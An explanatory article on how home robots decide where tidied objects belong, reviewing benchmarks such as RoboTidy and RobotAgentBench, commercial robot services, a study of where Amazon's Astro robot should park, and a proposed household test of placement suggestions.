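*RoboTidy* tests these steps in 500 photorealistic simulated scenes of living rooms, bedrooms and kitchens. It bases the acceptable containers for each object on the object's material or size, its purpose, safety and hygiene. When these criteria favour different containers, a preset order determines the first choice, but the others also count as correct.

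The best model for handling objects was π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence announced it in April 2025. The researchers trained it on 100 demonstrations of each action, then tested each action 100 times with unfamiliar scenes, objects and containers.

| Part of the job | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing an acceptable container without examples | 92.7% |
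| Picking up an object and placing it | 98.0% |
| Picking up an object and tossing it | 85.2% |
| Opening a container | 93.1% |
| Closing a container | 96.2% |
| Travelling to another room | 26% |

Travelling was by far the hardest part. The robot had two minutes, an instruction and camera images, but no map. The table reports that this model finished at its goal in 26 per cent of runs, but came close enough to it at any point in only 15 per cent. At least one of these figures is wrong, because a robot that finishes at its goal must have come close to it.

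The researchers tested choosing and handling together in ten unfamiliar scenes, using another model, RDT. It completed the actions for 76.3 per cent of objects and put 70.8 per cent in an acceptable container. Multiplying 76.3 per cent by the 92.7 per cent for choosing gives 70.7 per cent, so mistakes in choosing and handling seem roughly independent. Without the sorting step, the share in an acceptable container fell to 59.3 per cent.

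The researchers also tested a real two-armed robot at a workbench with 12 objects and three containers. The version trained on both real and simulated demonstrations sorted seven objects correctly according to the results table, but five according to the text. If seven is right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent.

### A robot that already knows the places

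*RobotAgentBench*, published in October 2026, recreates a room from a real home in simulation and varies it to make 50 layouts. In the tidying scenario, belongings and rubbish lie around the room. The robot receives a household memory, which describes where residents store their belongings and how they sort waste, but no list of jobs. For example, it has to notice a cap on the sofa, look up where it belongs in the household memory and hang it on the coat rack. It should not move anything already in the right place.

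The robot earns points for partial progress, starting when it touches the right object, and can lose them by disturbing something it has already put away. A run ends after 120 seconds without progress. The table gives the share of available points earned in tidying and the average share over all four scenarios, which also include preparing dinner, hosting guests and getting ready to go out.

| What controlled the robot | Tidying | Four scenarios |
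|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5, a model trained to produce movements | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, writing code | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing code | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 17.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code and calling on InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 20.7% | 10.8% |

The best system earned only about a fifth of the tidying points, although it had the household memory of where things belonged. The language models often made suitable plans but got stuck on one object, retrying until time ran out. Of the execution problems the researchers identified, 82 per cent were movements the robot could not make or did not complete, and 15 per cent were errors in the code or in how the model used the robot's controls.

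Finding the objects was also difficult. In a separate test, the robot only had to touch the objects that needed attention, and the best system touched 37 per cent of them. Systems did better at picking the one object that suited a described need, such as an umbrella for someone who wanted to keep their shoulders dry. The best system chose correctly 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers repeated some of the tests with a real robot in the original room. When Astra wrote the code, the average over four sample scenarios was 6.0 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for the same scenarios in simulation.

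π0.5 did much worse here than in *RoboTidy*. It earned 13.1 per cent of the points on tasks with explicit instructions and 1.1 per cent in the open-ended scenarios. The robots, training and scoring differed, but so did the length of the tasks. A single successful grasp is enough to move a cup, while putting a wallet in a drawer also requires the robot to cross the room and open and close the drawer.

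*RobotAgentBench* tests whether a robot can use known places, not whether it can infer them, because the household memory gives it the places. Researchers could adapt the benchmark by withholding the storage information and showing the robot the room as the residents normally keep it. They could then compare scores with and without the information to measure how much the robot loses by having to infer. At present, poor handling would hide much of that difference, because the robot would complete few placements, whether right or wrong.

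### Who decides where things go

In accounts of robots working in unfamiliar homes, an instruction, a remote operator or training data from other homes usually determines where an object goes. The residents' own arrangement has little documented influence on that choice.

Instructions play the largest part in research demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that follows new commands and recombines learned skills, for example to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. If a command names a place, the person giving it has already decided where the object goes. If the command is just "tidy the kitchen", the model has to rely on what it can see and on what people did in its training data.

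Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has also let outside developers upload data and adapt its models for their own robots. A developer could in principle train a robot on one household's habits this way, but someone would have to record enough examples of tidying in that home, which is more work than letting the robot look at the shelves.

In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the Astra model controlled a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot first explored the room, recording video and laser scans, which Astra used to build a three-dimensional copy. Astra then completed tasks by choosing from a library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. It needed no training specific to that kitchen.

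One request was to gather the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. The robot had to work out which objects the person meant, but the person had said what to do with them. In the other task, someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was, and the robot found the drawer from images it had saved while exploring.

Such images could also help a robot put things away. A robot that had seen the medicine in that drawer could return it there without instructions. But the images come from a single exploration, so they don't show whether the medicine is usually kept there.

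Training data from other homes has more influence on Memo, a robot that Sunday has been testing with families since autumn 2026. The company trains it on recordings of people doing chores in their own homes while wearing sensor gloves. In the autumn trial, Memo mainly folded and sorted laundry in homes it had not seen before. Other people's recordings are good for teaching folding, because a shirt folds in much the same way everywhere, but they can't show which drawer the shirt belongs in or which of two sisters owns it.

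Some demonstrations avoid this difficulty because the objects have obvious places. In eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*, a robot puts scattered toys in containers and tosses a pillow back onto a couch. A commonsense prior would be enough for both tasks.

Many of the robots available still get help from people. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to homes in late July 2026. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty bins and clear light clutter, and an adult must be home throughout the visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that remote technicians watch through the robots' cameras and take over when a robot gets stuck. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said the robot didn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly directed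 that part.

If technicians also direct the clearing of clutter, they have to guess where things belong or ask the adult who has stayed in the home, because they know as little about it as a robot does on its first day. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. The robot will then need another way to find out where things belong.

A second San Francisco service, Gatsby, may also use a remote operator, according to geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. Remote specialists step in at a laundry-folding business that uses Physical Intelligence's models in homes and laundromats. The Neo robot still needs help too, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Its advertised chores include unloading the dishwasher, which requires finding a place for every plate, pan and lid.

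### Where the robot itself should wait

Evidence from people who have lived with a robot is rare. Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, though they studied where the robot should park rather than where objects belong. They asked 84 employees of a technology company who had kept Astro, Amazon's wheeled robot, at home for at least two weeks. Most of these participants were paid testers.

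Each participant marked good and bad parking areas on a floor plan of their home. The researchers covered the space the robot could reach with points 25 centimetres apart, which gave 47,618 possible parking spots in 728 rooms or parts of rooms. Of these spots, 23 per cent were in areas marked good and 42 per cent were in areas marked bad. The researchers treated the unmarked spots as neutral.

They then trained a neural network to predict these ratings from the robot's map. For each spot, the network examines a surrounding square 3.2 metres wide that shows walls, furniture and open floor. It estimates the probability that the spot is bad, neutral or good, and scores it as

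0 × P(bad) + ½ × P(neutral) + 1 × P(good)

A spot with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.70. The robot would park at the highest-scoring spot in the room.

The main comparison was with an earlier method that estimates where people walk and keeps the robot out of their way. The network predicted ratings across the whole home better than that method did, by about half a standard deviation. Its top choice in each room was also better, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two methods did not differ significantly in predicting which rooms had an acceptable spot, and both chose much better spots than random selection did.

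In one comparison, the spots the network chose had an average rating of 0.565. The best possible average was about 0.65, because participants had marked no good spot in some rooms. The network seemed to have learned that people dislike a robot waiting in a hallway, even a wide one, or in the opening between two rooms. It also treated some dead ends, such as bathrooms and small nooks, as bad places, while the walking-path method had accepted some of these because a person could still get past.

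Participants disagreed about what made a spot good. One wanted the robot near a wall, where nobody would trip over it. Another preferred it in the open, where people could see it, and didn't mind it in the middle of the room. The scoring formula can't represent this disagreement. If half the participants would call a spot good and the other half bad, a robot that parks there will annoy half of them, but the spot scores 0.5, the same as one that everyone considers neutral.

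Bryant and colleagues note that their data can't separate personal taste from features of a home that the map doesn't show. They also compared the network's choices with marks on a plan, rather than parking the robot in the chosen spots and seeing whether anyone moved it.

### A test for an ordinary home

A small research group or a curious household could run that kind of test on objects. They would need a camera and a method that suggests places, but not a robot, because a person can carry the objects.

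1. Get consent from every resident. Leave out medicines, sharp objects, valuables and anything someone may need in a hurry.
2. Photograph the same shelves, drawers and tables on at least three days over two weeks, at different times of day. List which object is on which surface, and have the residents correct the list.
3. Pick 20 objects at random, write down where they were, and remove them. Close any gaps before taking the final photographs, because a jar-sized space beside the jam gives away the answer.
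4. Remove ten of the 20 from the earlier lists and cover them in the earlier photographs, so that they are new to the method.
5. Have the method suggest a place for each object. Get suggestions from the same method without any information about this home, and from a visitor who has seen only the photographs.
6. Ask each resident separately to mark every place they would accept for each object, including leaving it out. Do this before they see any suggestions.
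7. Return the objects. Where the method's suggestion differs from the original place, toss a coin to decide which of the two to use. Leave a sealed list of the places in case someone can't find something.
8. Come back after four weeks, photograph everything again and count what the residents have moved. Ask which objects they used and which they couldn't find.

Steps 5 and 6 measure placement accuracy and the share of suggestions that residents would accept. The acceptance share should be reported separately for each resident, because an average can hide disagreement. If Alice accepts 80 per cent of the suggestions and Ben accepts 70 per cent, the average is 75 per cent, but the share they both accept is somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent.

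The coin toss matters because residents move things for many reasons. Suppose the test covers 20 homes and 400 objects, and the method's suggestion differs from the original place for 160 of them. The testers put 80 in the suggested places and 80 in the original ones. Four weeks later, the residents have moved 48 of the first group (60 per cent) and 12 of the second (15 per cent). They would probably have moved about 15 per cent of the first group anyway, so the method's choices account for the other 45 percentage points.

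Some objects, like the mug behind the sofa, will stay put only because nobody has needed or found them. If the residents used or looked for only 60 of the 80 objects in the suggested places, including the 48 they moved, they rejected 80 per cent of the placements they had a chance to judge.

Objects in the same home are not independent, so the testers should calculate the difference between the two groups within each home and then average across homes. If that difference has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between homes, the average over 20 homes has a standard error of about 9 points, which is enough to detect a difference of 45 points but not one of 10. A single household can't measure a rate this way, but it can learn which of its habits the method misses.

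The testers should also record where each object ends up. If a resident returns it to its original place, the method was probably wrong. If a resident moves it to a third place, perhaps neither of the first two suited anyone. If the residents leave it where the method suggested and say they prefer it there, the suggestion succeeded.
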